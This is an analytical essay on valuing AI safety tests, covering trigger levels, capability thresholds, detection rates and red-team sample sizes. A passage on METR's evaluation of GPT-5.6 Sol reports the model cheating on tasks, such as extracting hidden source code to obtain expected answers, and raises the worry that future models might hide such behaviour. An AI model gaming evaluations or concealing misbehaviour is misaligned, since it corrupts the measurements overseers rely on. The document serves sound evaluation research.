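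Health economists often need to value a study that would settle one uncertain quantity while leaving others open. They use the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning one input, or one group of inputs, exactly. For an input *x* and actions *a*, it is

E[max over *a* of E(U(*a*) | *x*)] − max over *a* of E(U(*a*))

where E means the expected value and U(*a*) is the utility of action *a*. This is the calculation from the previous section, with the possible values of *x* in place of test results and the other inputs left uncertain. The 0 and the 2.25 for a developer who doesn't know about the filters are both values of partial perfect information.

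Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, consider a policy that would halve the fine-particle pollution from transport. The decision-maker will adopt it if it is expected to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is 375, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 800, so without more information the decision-maker would not adopt it. Learning all the uncertain inputs would be worth the equivalent of 31 strokes prevented. Learning only the share of pollution that comes from transport would be worth 14, and learning only how strongly pollution affects the risk of stroke would be worth 5. Learning only the present level of pollution, which is also uncertain, would be worth less than 1.

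According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, an input tends to be more valuable the more uncertain it is, the more it affects the payoffs, and the more uncertain the decision itself is.

### Why the values don't add up

The three inputs in the pollution example are worth less than 20 strokes when valued one at a time, compared with 31 when valued together. This is probably because the estimate of 375 is well short of 500, so it would usually take good news about at least two inputs to justify the policy.

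The values of learning each input alone can also add up to more than the value of learning everything. *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* (Madan, Ades and colleagues, 2014) considers whether to give intravenous fluids to African children with severe malaria, and which of three fluids to use. If the health service will pay $250 for a year of healthy life, learning everything is worth $561 per child, but the values of the nine inputs taken singly add up to $718. Most of this total comes from two inputs: the chance that early neurological damage will be permanent ($239), and how much more such damage occurs among children whom the fluids save ($243). Both affect how many of these survivors will have lasting disabilities, so learning one probably removes some of the reason for learning the other.

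Yet within the same analysis, some inputs are worth more together. The effects of the three fluids on deaths and the effect on neurological damage are worth $319 when valued separately and $342 as a group. A single trial could measure them all, so the group value should be used to decide whether to run it.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) formally defines two pieces of information as substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and as complements if having one makes the other more valuable. The definitions apply to a particular decision and prior, so two tests can be complements for one developer and substitutes for another.

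In the malware example with moderate stakes, learning about either the filters or the malware ability alone is worth nothing, but learning about both is worth 1.25. A developer who considered the two tests one at a time would wrongly reject both. With high stakes, learning about the filters is worth 5, learning about the ability is worth 2.25, and learning about both is worth 5. A developer who has already tested the filters would therefore gain nothing from the malware test.

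*Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (2015) shows that adding an input to a group never lowers the group's value, but the increase may be very small. In the malaria analysis, learning how many years of healthy life a surviving child gains is worth $73 by itself. Adding it to one group of inputs already worth $546 raises that group's value by at most $15. A developer with several tests planned should therefore value the next one assuming the others will take place.

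The malaria figures are only an illustration of the method. Madan and colleagues had almost no data on long-term neurological damage, and chose values that would keep the results for those inputs above zero. They also say they may have understated the uncertainty about the treatments. In their model, some fluid was always a better choice than none, but the large trial that followed found that the fluids did harm. This kind of analysis can include the value of discovering such a result only if its priors allow for it.

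### Checking an AI system that inspects welds

Engineers X-ray welds in pipes, bridges and pressure vessels to look for faults. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, ask when an image classifier should do part of this work, and how much more testing of the classifier would be worth paying for. ("ALARP" stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British standard for acceptable risk.)

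Their classifier sorts images into four types: no anomaly, cracking, porosity, and lack of penetration, which means that weld metal is missing from the joint. They tried it on 246 test images and compared three strategies. In the first, an inspector examines every image for £350 and never makes a mistake. In the second, the operator repairs whatever the classifier reports. The third is a hybrid, in which an inspector checks an image only if the classifier reports cracking or lack of penetration. Repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. A missed lack of penetration leads to a failure costing nearly £100,000 on average, a missed crack costs half as much, and missed porosity a tenth. The expected costs per image are:

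| True state of the weld | Inspector | Classifier only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

For welds with no anomaly, more testing of the classifier is worth nothing, even though the classifier wrongly reported a fault in 5 of 77 such images. On these welds, the hybrid is never worse than using the classifier alone, because a £350 inspection costs less than an unnecessary repair for a crack or lack of penetration. The hybrid is also better than inspecting everything unless the classifier reports porosity in most sound welds, which the test results make very unlikely.

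More testing is worth most for lack of penetration, even though the classifier identified all 60 images of this defect correctly. Di Francesco and colleagues estimate that it could still miss about 1 in 64. At nearly £100,000 per miss, this adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each image and makes the inspector the better choice. If further testing showed that the true miss rate was below about 0.35%, the classifier alone would be cheaper. The researchers calculate that perfect knowledge of its reliability would be worth up to £5,107 for every 100 radiographs with lack of penetration. The classifier got 8 of 45 porosity images wrong, but more testing there is worth less.

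These figures rest on strong assumptions, including that the inspector never errs and that every fault left unrepaired causes a failure. The way the researchers combine the types of weld is also a problem. They find the best strategy separately for each type, with and without further testing, and only then average the results, weighted by how common each type is. This is the product from the start of this section, and it is right only if the operator knows the type of each weld before choosing how to inspect it, in which case the operator would not need to inspect it at all.

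In practice, an operator has to choose one strategy for a mixed batch of welds. Di Francesco and colleagues recognise this when they compare strategies. They find that, if the three faults are equally common, the hybrid is best once about 84.5% of welds have no anomaly, and inspecting everything is better below that. They don't apply the same reasoning to the value of further testing, and the study's figures suggest that this could make their estimates of that value too high or too low.

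If 99% of welds are sound and 1% have lack of penetration, further testing is worth practically nothing. The hybrid saves £306 on every sound weld, so the classifier would have to miss about a third of the faulty welds to cancel out the savings. After 60 correct answers out of 60, further testing has almost no chance of revealing a miss rate that high. The weighted average puts the value of further testing at about 51 pence per image, which is too high.

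Now suppose that 84.5% of welds are sound and the three faults are equally common. The inspector and the hybrid then cost the same on average, so almost any new information about the classifier's error rates would decide which one to use. The weighted average gives a value of less than £8 per image, but a rough calculation for the whole batch, using the study's costs and test results, gives more than £30.

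### Pilots that measure errors but not benefits

A company deciding whether to expand its use of an AI system needs to know how often the system makes mistakes and how much it helps. Some experiments can answer only one of these questions. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out a framework for funding such experiments and applies it to invented data on systems that handle customer refunds. One system recommends refunds to staff, another pays them after a person approves each one, and a third pays them without approval up to a limit.

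| Refund system | Experiment | Cost | Value for the expansion decision | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Live pilot | $80,000 | $151,051 | Fund it |
| Pays after approval | Live pilot | $140,000 | $335,104 | Redesign the proposal first |
| Pays without approval | Live pilot | $200,000 | $86,105 | Don't run it |
| Pays without approval | Shadow run | $15,000 | $0 | Run it for information about risk |

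In a shadow run, the system makes decisions about real requests, but the company doesn't act on those decisions. Staff can count the mistakes the system would have made, but they can't see how much time or money it would have saved, so Srivastava gives the run zero value for judging benefits. The run is meant to help the company decide whether the system is reliable enough for a live pilot in which a person approves each refund.

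The pilot of the approval-based system has the highest calculated value and would rank first if only benefits counted. Its $335,104 is the value of learning whether the system would pay off at the proposed scale. But under the framework's risk rules, the company couldn't approve the system at that scale even if every safeguard worked, so no result from the pilot could lead to the expansion. Srivastava therefore recommends redesigning the proposal before reconsidering the pilot.

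The shadow run's value of zero depends on treating risk and benefit separately. Mistaken refunds cost money, so the error rate also affects the system's overall payoff. If a high enough error rate would lead the company to abandon the system, learning that rate has some value for the overall decision, even if the company learns nothing about the benefits. Srivastava leaves the value of the risk information out of the model, so following the framework means spending $15,000 on the shadow run without an estimate of what the company would get in return.

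## What is a score with a trigger level worth?

Most of the tests so far have had two results, flag or clear. Many tests of AI models produce a score instead, and the developer sets a trigger level in advance, at which it will act. The same valuation method works for these tests, but it averages over the whole range of scores instead of two results. The value depends on where the trigger level is, and a badly placed one can make a test worse than no test.

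### The value of a score

Suppose a model's true capability is a number, *c*, and a precaution, such as holding the model back, has a net benefit of *c* − *k*, where *k* is the break-even level. The precaution gains 2 if the model is two units above that level and loses 2 if it is two units below.

The developer doesn't know *c*. Before the test, the possible values of *c* follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The test produces a score *x*, which is *c* plus a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.

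A high score can come from a capable model or from a lucky error, so the best estimate after the test lies between the prior mean and the score:

*m* = μ + *w* × (*x* − μ), where *w* = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

The weight *w* is close to 1 for a precise test and close to 0 for a very noisy one. The developer should take the precaution if *m* is above *k*.

Before running the test, the developer can't know *m* but can work out how much it is likely to vary. Its mean is μ and its standard deviation is *s* = σ√*w*, which equals σ for a test without error and 0 for a useless test, because a useless test never moves the estimate.

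Suppose that μ is below *k*, so the default action is to go without the precaution. Only an estimate above *k* changes the decision, and the gain from switching is then *m* − *k*. Let *d* = (*k* − μ)/*s*, which is the distance from the prior mean to the break-even level in units of *s*. Averaging the gain over all the estimates above *k* gives

Value = *s* ∫ (*z* − *d*) φ(*z*) d*z*, with *z* running from *d* to infinity

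= *s*[φ(*d*) − *d*(1 − Φ(*d*))]

Here *z* is how far the estimate ends up above μ, also in units of *s*. φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, or e^(−*z*²/2)/√(2π). Φ(*d*) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of *d*, so 1 − Φ(*d*) is the probability that the score changes the decision. The last line follows because the integral of *z*φ(*z*) from *d* upwards is φ(*d*). If the prior mean is above the break-even level, the default is to take the precaution, and the formula still works with *d* measured in the other direction.

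### A worked case

If the break-even level is 0, the prior mean is −1, and both standard deviations are 1, the score and the prior get equal weight. Then *s* is about 0.71 and *d* is about 1.41, so the formula gives a value of 0.025. For perfect information, *s* and *d* are both 1 and the value is 0.083, so the test is worth less than a third as much as perfect information.

After a raw score of *x*, the estimate of a model's capability is (*x* − 1)/2, which is above the break-even level of 0 only if the score is above +1. A trigger level of 0 would be too low, because models that score exactly 0 have an average capability of −0.5, and for them the precaution isn't worth taking. The table shows how the trigger level affects the value of the test.

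| Raw score at which the developer acts | Chance of acting | Value compared with no test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | −0.020 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.025 |
| 1.5 | 4% | 0.021 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.013 |

A free test can't have a negative value for someone who responds to it in the best way. The loss in the first row arises because the rule commits the developer to a bad response. In this case, a trigger level that is too high wastes part of the test's value, but only a level below about 0.2 makes the developer worse off than without the test.

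In general, the best trigger level is

*k* + (τ²/σ²) × (*k* − μ)

The noisier the test, the further the trigger level should be from the break-even level. If the error in the worked case had a standard deviation of 0.5, the trigger level would be 0.25 and the test would be worth 0.059. If the standard deviation were 2, the trigger level would be 4 and the test would be worth only 0.002.

Like a two-result test, a score is worth more when the prior is closer to the break-even point. With a prior mean of 0 instead of −1, the original test would be worth 0.28, about eleven times as much. With a prior mean of −3, it would be worth almost nothing.

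A developer who wants to release a model could choose a low prior mean to justify a high trigger level. If the prior mean should have been 0, the right trigger level is 0, and acting only above +1 reduces the test's value by 0.06. The opposite mistake, acting above 0 when the prior mean is really −1, reduces it by about 0.045. So neither a higher nor a lower trigger level is automatically more careful, as long as the losses on the two sides of the break-even level are equally steep. The prior also needs regular revision, because a prior based on older models will be too low if each new model is more capable than the last.

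### Safety margins

For a dangerous capability, the losses from a wrong decision are unlikely to rise equally steeply on both sides of the break-even level. Taking a precaution with a model slightly below that level wastes part of the precaution's cost, while a model well above it, without the precaution, might help someone cause a disaster.

Suppose that each unit of capability above the break-even level counts ten times as much as before, so the precaution gains 10 instead of 1 for a model one unit above it. The payoffs below the level stay the same. A model with a best estimate of exactly 0 is equally likely to be above or below the level, but the possible losses above it are now ten times as large, so the precaution is worth taking at a lower estimate. In the worked case, the break-even estimate falls from 0 to −0.64, and the best trigger level for the raw score falls from +1 to about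 −0.27. The test is worth about 0.58 with the new trigger level, but only 0.37 with the old one.

This is the argument for a safety margin, meaning a gap between the capability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile and the lower estimate at which the developer takes it. Steep losses alone don't justify one, because if the test had no error, the developer would know the true capability and could act at exactly 0. The margin should be proportional to the uncertainty that remains after the test, so a more precise test allows a smaller margin. That uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.71 here, and the margin should be 0.28 standard deviations if losses are twice as steep above 0 as below it, 0.90 if they are ten times as steep, and 1.72 if they are a hundred times as steep.

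In the worked case, the low prior mean raised the trigger level by 1 above the break-even level, and the steeper losses lowered it by about 1.27. If the losses were more than about 13 times as steep, the developer should take the precaution if no test is run, and only a low score could change that decision.

Some tests also give scores that are too low on average, because the evaluators didn't get the best performance the model can produce. The developer should lower the trigger level by the average shortfall, in addition to any safety margin.

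### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All of this assumes that the break-even level is known, but someone has to work out how much capability is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways of stating a limit. A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before it needs more safeguards. A risk threshold states directly how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage.

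Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI models change with every release, so they lack the long records used to estimate such risks for aircraft and reactors.

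Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle, because harm is what people care about, but that estimates of risk from AI are too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk model links the two. It lists the steps from a capability to a harm, with an estimate of how likely each step is.

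Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance that its model contributes to a major cyberattack within a year. Its risk model puts the chance at 0.25% for a model at capability level 2 and doubles it with each further level, so the capability threshold is level 4. If new safeguards stop three quarters of attacks, the threshold rises to level 6. But if the risk model understates the danger by a factor of four, the threshold without those safeguards should have been level 2.

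A capability threshold therefore depends on a risk estimate as much as a risk threshold does, though the uncertainty is harder to see once the result is a single level. The main advantage of a capability threshold is that the company makes the estimate before it has a finished model waiting for release, when it has less reason to want a particular answer. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

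Both kinds of threshold differ from a trigger level. A threshold at level 4 is about what the model can actually do, while a trigger level is about its score on the test. To convert one into the other, a developer has to allow for the prior, the test's error and the shape of the losses.

At least one major developer still uses capability thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety of three models released that July, sorts them into levels such as High and the more dangerous Critical. All three were rated High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, but none reached High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI used five sets of tasks to help judge self-improvement, including 41 real bugs from its own research, so no single score acted as the trigger. It had also replaced some older tests, including one on which models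 were close to the top score and another with problems they couldn't solve under the test conditions.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first externally released model to reach the High threshold for self-improvement, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi.

### Noticing that a model has crossed a threshold

Developers test a series of increasingly capable models, so they also need to know how soon a test will reveal that one has crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) describe this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place every danger on a single scale and assume that each test checks for danger at a particular point on it, with no false positives. A model's estimated danger is the highest point at which a test detects anything.

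The central quantity is the detection rate, *r*, which measures how thoroughly the tests cover each stretch of the scale. If the rate is constant and a model is a distance *g* beyond the threshold, the tests miss the crossing with probability e^(−*rg*). For a model one unit past the threshold, that probability is 14% with a detection rate of 2 and 61% with a rate of 0.5.

Bova and colleagues use the scale to compare two sets of tests, with detection rates of 2 and 0.5. Danger ranges from 0 to 10 and rises by one unit per time step, and the threshold is 5. The better tests detect the crossing after half a step on average. The weaker ones take about a step and a half when they detect it, and there is an 8% chance that they still haven't done so when danger reaches 10.

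Both sets of tests also understate the danger, because they can fail to find something that is there but can't find something that isn't. Once danger is well above zero, the average shortfall is close to 1/*r*, or half a unit for the better tests and two units for the weaker ones. (Bova and colleagues describe this bias as positive, but they define it as the estimate minus the true value, which makes it negative.)

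Thin coverage beyond the threshold is the most serious weakness. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above a danger level of 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, the weaker tests have a 40% chance of missing the crossing. The better tests have only about a 10% chance of missing it, since they will probably detect it between 5 and 6. If the threshold is above the drop, both sets of tests will miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

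The opposite approach, putting almost all the effort into tests for levels above 6, delays detection by about a step compared with full coverage. The estimates before detection are also far too low, so people get little warning that the threshold is near. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe dangers.

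The model has no payoffs, so it can't value a test by itself, but they are simple to add. Suppose a developer without a precaution loses one unit per time step for each unit of danger above the threshold. If danger keeps rising until the tests detect the crossing, the expected loss before detection is 1/*r*², which is 0.25 with the better tests and 4 with the weaker ones. Quadrupling the detection rate reduces the loss to a sixteenth, because earlier detection both shortens the developer's exposure and limits how far the danger rises.

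The same model gives another way to set a safety margin. To have a 90% chance of an alarm by the time danger reaches the threshold, the developer should act on any detection within 2.3/*r* units below the threshold. This margin is 1.15 units for the better tests and 4.6 for the weaker ones. With a threshold of 5, the weaker tests would need a trigger level of 0.4, which almost any model tested would reach, so the developer would do better to improve the tests.

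These detection rates are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues looked at two sets of real evaluations and concluded they couldn't infer the rates from them. They acknowledge that real tests can have false positives, and that competition might lead companies to spend less on hard tests just as those become necessary. They also worry that staff facing a deadline will dismiss an early warning as a false positive and put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

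### The disputed score of GPT-5.6 Sol

False positives became a practical problem in June 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

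The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A disputed score can still settle a decision if every reasonable way of calculating it leads to the same action. If a developer had promised extra safeguards at 10 hours, all three estimates would trigger them. If the trigger were 20 hours, the decision would depend on how the cheating was scored. Even METR's usual method would leave some doubt, because its interval extends to 40 hours.

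In an earlier and easier case, from November 2025, METR measured the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting its cheating as success raised this to 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven faulty tasks instead gave 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also considered how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months and judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. Its conclusion was therefore the same under all three figures.

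METR didn't regard any of the estimates for Sol as a robust measurement, but still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI's summary of the evaluation gives slightly different grounds. It mentions other test results and reports of incidents but leaves out the trend, while METR discusses the incidents mainly as evidence about the model's behaviour.

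The formula for *w* shows why such noisy results should carry little weight. Suppose the trend had led METR to expect a time horizon of 16 hours, with a standard deviation of one doubling (both figures are invented). The 95% interval around 11.3 hours covers three doublings and the interval around 71 hours covers almost ten, which imply errors of about 0.8 and 2.5 doublings. The two results then get weights of 0.63 and 0.14, and the updated estimates are about 13 and 20 hours. The estimates differ by a factor of only about one and a half, although the measurements differ by a factor of six. The calculation is rough, partly because the second interval is very lopsided.

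METR's reliance on the trend was therefore reasonable, and some evidence favoured the lowest figure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In November 2025, METR had also projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. However, a trend is least helpful for judging whether a new model has broken it. The benchmark scores also came from the company that wanted to release the model, and METR said its evaluation shouldn't be treated as robust formal oversight.

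How to score the cheating depends partly on the decision. If the question is whether a model can do research that takes a person weeks, copying a hidden answer shouldn't count as success. But counting it as failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If the question is whether to trust the model with access to a company's systems, the cheating is itself evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was open enough to detect, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to hide it.

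METR's tasks may also be too short for the decisions that matter most. In the 2025 evaluation, METR estimated the highest score its tasks could support by combining the best result of any model on each task. The estimate was about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. If the trigger level is above 20 hours, a test like this can show that a model is well below it but can't reliably show that a model has crossed it. The test is therefore of little use to a developer who plans to release the model, though a low score could still persuade a developer who plans to hold it back to release it.

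METR has since tried to extend the range. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task that called for judgement, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

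## How much is a clean result worth when the failure is rare?

Some safety tests look for occasional failures instead of producing a score. A model might refuse to help with a crime 199 times out of 200 and comply once. To look for such failures, a developer sends the model many prompts and counts the harmful answers. If failures are rare, the count will often be zero, and the developer has to decide how reassuring that result is.

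### The default action decides which result has value

Suppose that an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable model does so for 0.5%. Needlessly delaying an acceptable model causes a loss of 1 unit, and releasing an unsafe one causes a loss of 100. The developer should then release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%.

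A developer who thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable will hold it by default, so only a reassuring result could change the decision. Suppose this developer runs 520 prompts and sees no failures. An acceptable model is about 14 times as likely as an unsafe one to produce that result, so the probability of danger falls from 50% to 6.8%. That is still well above the break-even probability, so the developer should still hold. No other result would be more reassuring, so the test has no value for this decision, even though it is informative.

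Suppose a developer starts with odds of 1 to 200 that a model is unsafe and plans to release it, so only failures can change the decision. Five or more failures in 520 prompts would raise the odds above 1 to 100. An unsafe model fails that often 59% of the time and an acceptable one 12% of the time, so the test is worth 0.17 units.

### How much evidence a clean sheet carries

In July 2026, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how many prompts a developer needs for a clean sheet to count as good evidence. If the prompts are independent, a model with failure rate *p* gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Writing *u* for the failure rate of an unsafe model and *a* for that of an acceptable one, the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is

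[(1 − *u*)/(1 − *a*)]^*n*

For 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, this is 0.073, or 1/13.7. The developer can release if the ratio is no higher than some standard τ, which requires

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *u*)/(1 − *a*)]

or roughly −ln τ/(*u* − *a*) when failures are rare.

Kaur derives τ from the decision. If *L* is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and *O* is the prior odds of danger, then

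τ = 1/(*L* × *O*)

When *L* is 100 and the odds of failure start out even, τ is 0.01, so a clean result has to lower those odds by a factor of 100. If the odds started at 1 to 10, a factor of 10 would be enough.

With these losses, releasing the model requires stronger evidence than the conventional standard of 95% confidence. No failures in 520 prompts puts the failure rate below 0.57% at that standard, so a developer who followed it would rule out a rate of 1% and mistakenly release the model.

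The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as failures become rarer. Kaur gives these figures for a clean sheet, assuming that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one:

| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Prompts for a 2-fold shift | For a 10-fold shift | For a 100-fold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
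| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A fixed testing budget therefore limits how far any single result can move the odds, a limit Kaur calls the evidential ceiling. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if an unsafe model fails less often than about once in 70,000 prompts. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur doesn't claim that failures involving weapons of mass destruction are this rare, since nobody has measured their rate well. But if they are, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

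These bounds also assume that the test prompts resemble what users will send. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were much more similar to each other than to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts could still resemble what attackers send. A clean test result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless there is some reason to think the test prompts resemble the prompts sent in use.

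### A single failure compared with a clean sheet

Kaur also asks whether one failure tells a developer more than a clean sheet does. If an unsafe model fails twice as often as an acceptable one, a failure doubles the odds of danger, while all the prompts without a failure push the odds down. For 520 prompts, the results are:

| Failure rate of an unsafe model | No failures | Exactly one failure |
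|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7-fold towards acceptable | 6.8-fold towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7-fold towards acceptable | 1.8-fold towards acceptable |
| 0.1% | 1.3-fold towards acceptable | 1.5-fold towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 1.03-fold towards acceptable | 1.95-fold towards unsafe |

A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the unsafe model's failure rate is below about ln(*u*/*a*)/[2*n*(1 − *a*/*u*)], which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger. This threshold falls as the number of prompts rises.

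Kaur uses this to argue that critics have gone too far in dismissing safety tests, because a clean result can outweigh a failure. But above a rate of about 0.27%, twice the crossing point, a single failure also suggests that the model is acceptable, since an unsafe one would probably have failed more often. At a rate of 1%, the comparison shows only that no failures are more reassuring than one. The rate must be between 0.13% and 0.27% for a clean result to outweigh a failure that suggests the model is unsafe.

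All of this is about how often a model fails. A separate question is whether the model can produce a dangerous output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon. One failure that testers can reproduce almost settles that question. A clean result is almost no evidence that the model can't produce the output, because a model that can but rarely does would probably pass too.

### What the test is worth before anyone runs it

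Kaur's formulas give the strength of the evidence from a clean result that a developer already has. To value the test in advance, the developer also needs to know how likely it is to produce a result good enough to change the decision. The table gives this probability for the developer with even odds, who will hold the model back unless the test shifts the odds 100-fold.

| Prompts | Most failures that still justify release | Chance an acceptable model passes | Chance an unsafe model passes | Value of the test |
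|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | No result is good enough | – | – | 0 |
| 915 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.00002 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 22% | 0.07% | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 29 | 82% | 0.09% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 98% | 0.01% | 0.49 |

A clean run of 915 prompts just meets the standard, but the test is almost worthless. An acceptable model fails once in 200 prompts on average, so it has only a 1% chance of getting through 915 without a failure. Even if it does, the developer gains very little, because the resulting odds make releasing and holding the model almost equally good.

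The larger tests are worth more because a model can fail some prompts and still pass. Each failure doubles the odds of danger, and about 139 further prompts without a failure offset it. The developer can therefore release a model after no failures in 915 prompts, one in 1,053, and so on up to 29 in 5,000. An acceptable model should fail about 25 times in 5,000 prompts and an unsafe one about 50 times, so a limit of 29 separates them well. The test is then worth 0.37 units, compared with 0.5 for perfect information. A developer who required no failures in 5,000 prompts would almost never release anything.

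These values depend heavily on how much the failure rates of the two kinds of model differ. If an acceptable model fails on only 0.01% of prompts instead of 0.5%, a clean run of 520 shifts the odds about 177-fold. An acceptable model would have a clean run 95% of the time, and the test would be worth 0.21 units instead of nothing. Before running a test, the developer should therefore decide what failure rate would be acceptable and estimate how often a model that met that standard would actually fail.

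Similar prompts make a test less valuable. Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 5,000 prompts count as about 2,630 independent ones. By this rough method, the value of the test drops from 0.37 to about 0.15.

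Repeating a prompt that rarely causes failures similarly adds to the test count without adding much evidence about other prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each prompt to each model three times. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, the model never failed. Most of the failures came from a small group of prompts, several of which produced a failure every time.

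### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In the table, the first 914 prompts add no value, the next few thousand add a lot, and the last 5,000 add less. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz explained the slow start in 1984 by showing that, under fairly mild conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. So if information is ever worth something, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) extends the result and shows where it fails.

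To see why it holds, let θ be the amount of information, with θ = 0 for a useless test. Let P(*s*) be the prior probability of state *s*, and U(*a*, *s*) the utility of action *a* in that state. The expected utility of choosing after the result is

V(θ) = Σ P(*s*) Σ P(*r* | *s*, θ) × U(*a*(*r*, θ), *s*)

where the first sum is over states, the second is over results, and *a*(*r*, θ) is the best action after result *r*. At θ = 0, this is the default action *d* for every result. A slight increase in θ has two effects:

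- The best action may change slightly. Since *d* was already the best choice, a small move away from it makes no difference to a first approximation.
- The probabilities of the results change slightly. But each result still leads to roughly the same action, and in each state the probabilities must add up to 1, so the changes cancel out.

The slope of V at zero is therefore zero. The result is stronger when the developer can only release or hold. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, points out that with a limited number of actions, information that barely moves the prior usually leaves the same action best, so it is worth exactly nothing. This is why the value of 520 prompts is zero rather than very small.

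The result has exceptions. Chade and Schlee show that a small amount of information can have value if the decision-maker starts out indifferent between actions, or if even a weak test occasionally reveals the truth. Suppose acceptable models never fail, so one failure proves a model is unsafe. A developer who starts at odds of 1 to 200 and plans to release gains about 0.005 units from the first prompt, because it might reveal a failure. A developer who starts at even odds and plans to hold gains nothing from the first 458 prompts, because it takes 459 clean ones to shift the odds 100-fold.

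Whitmeyer mainly argues that the result depends on how people measure information. If they measure it as the average change in belief, and the decision-maker can choose the most useful test of each size, even a small amount has value and there are no increasing returns. A developer could do this by running a large test with a small probability instead of always running a small one. A 1% chance of running 5,000 prompts uses 50 prompts on average and is worth 0.0037 units, while always running 50 prompts is worth nothing.

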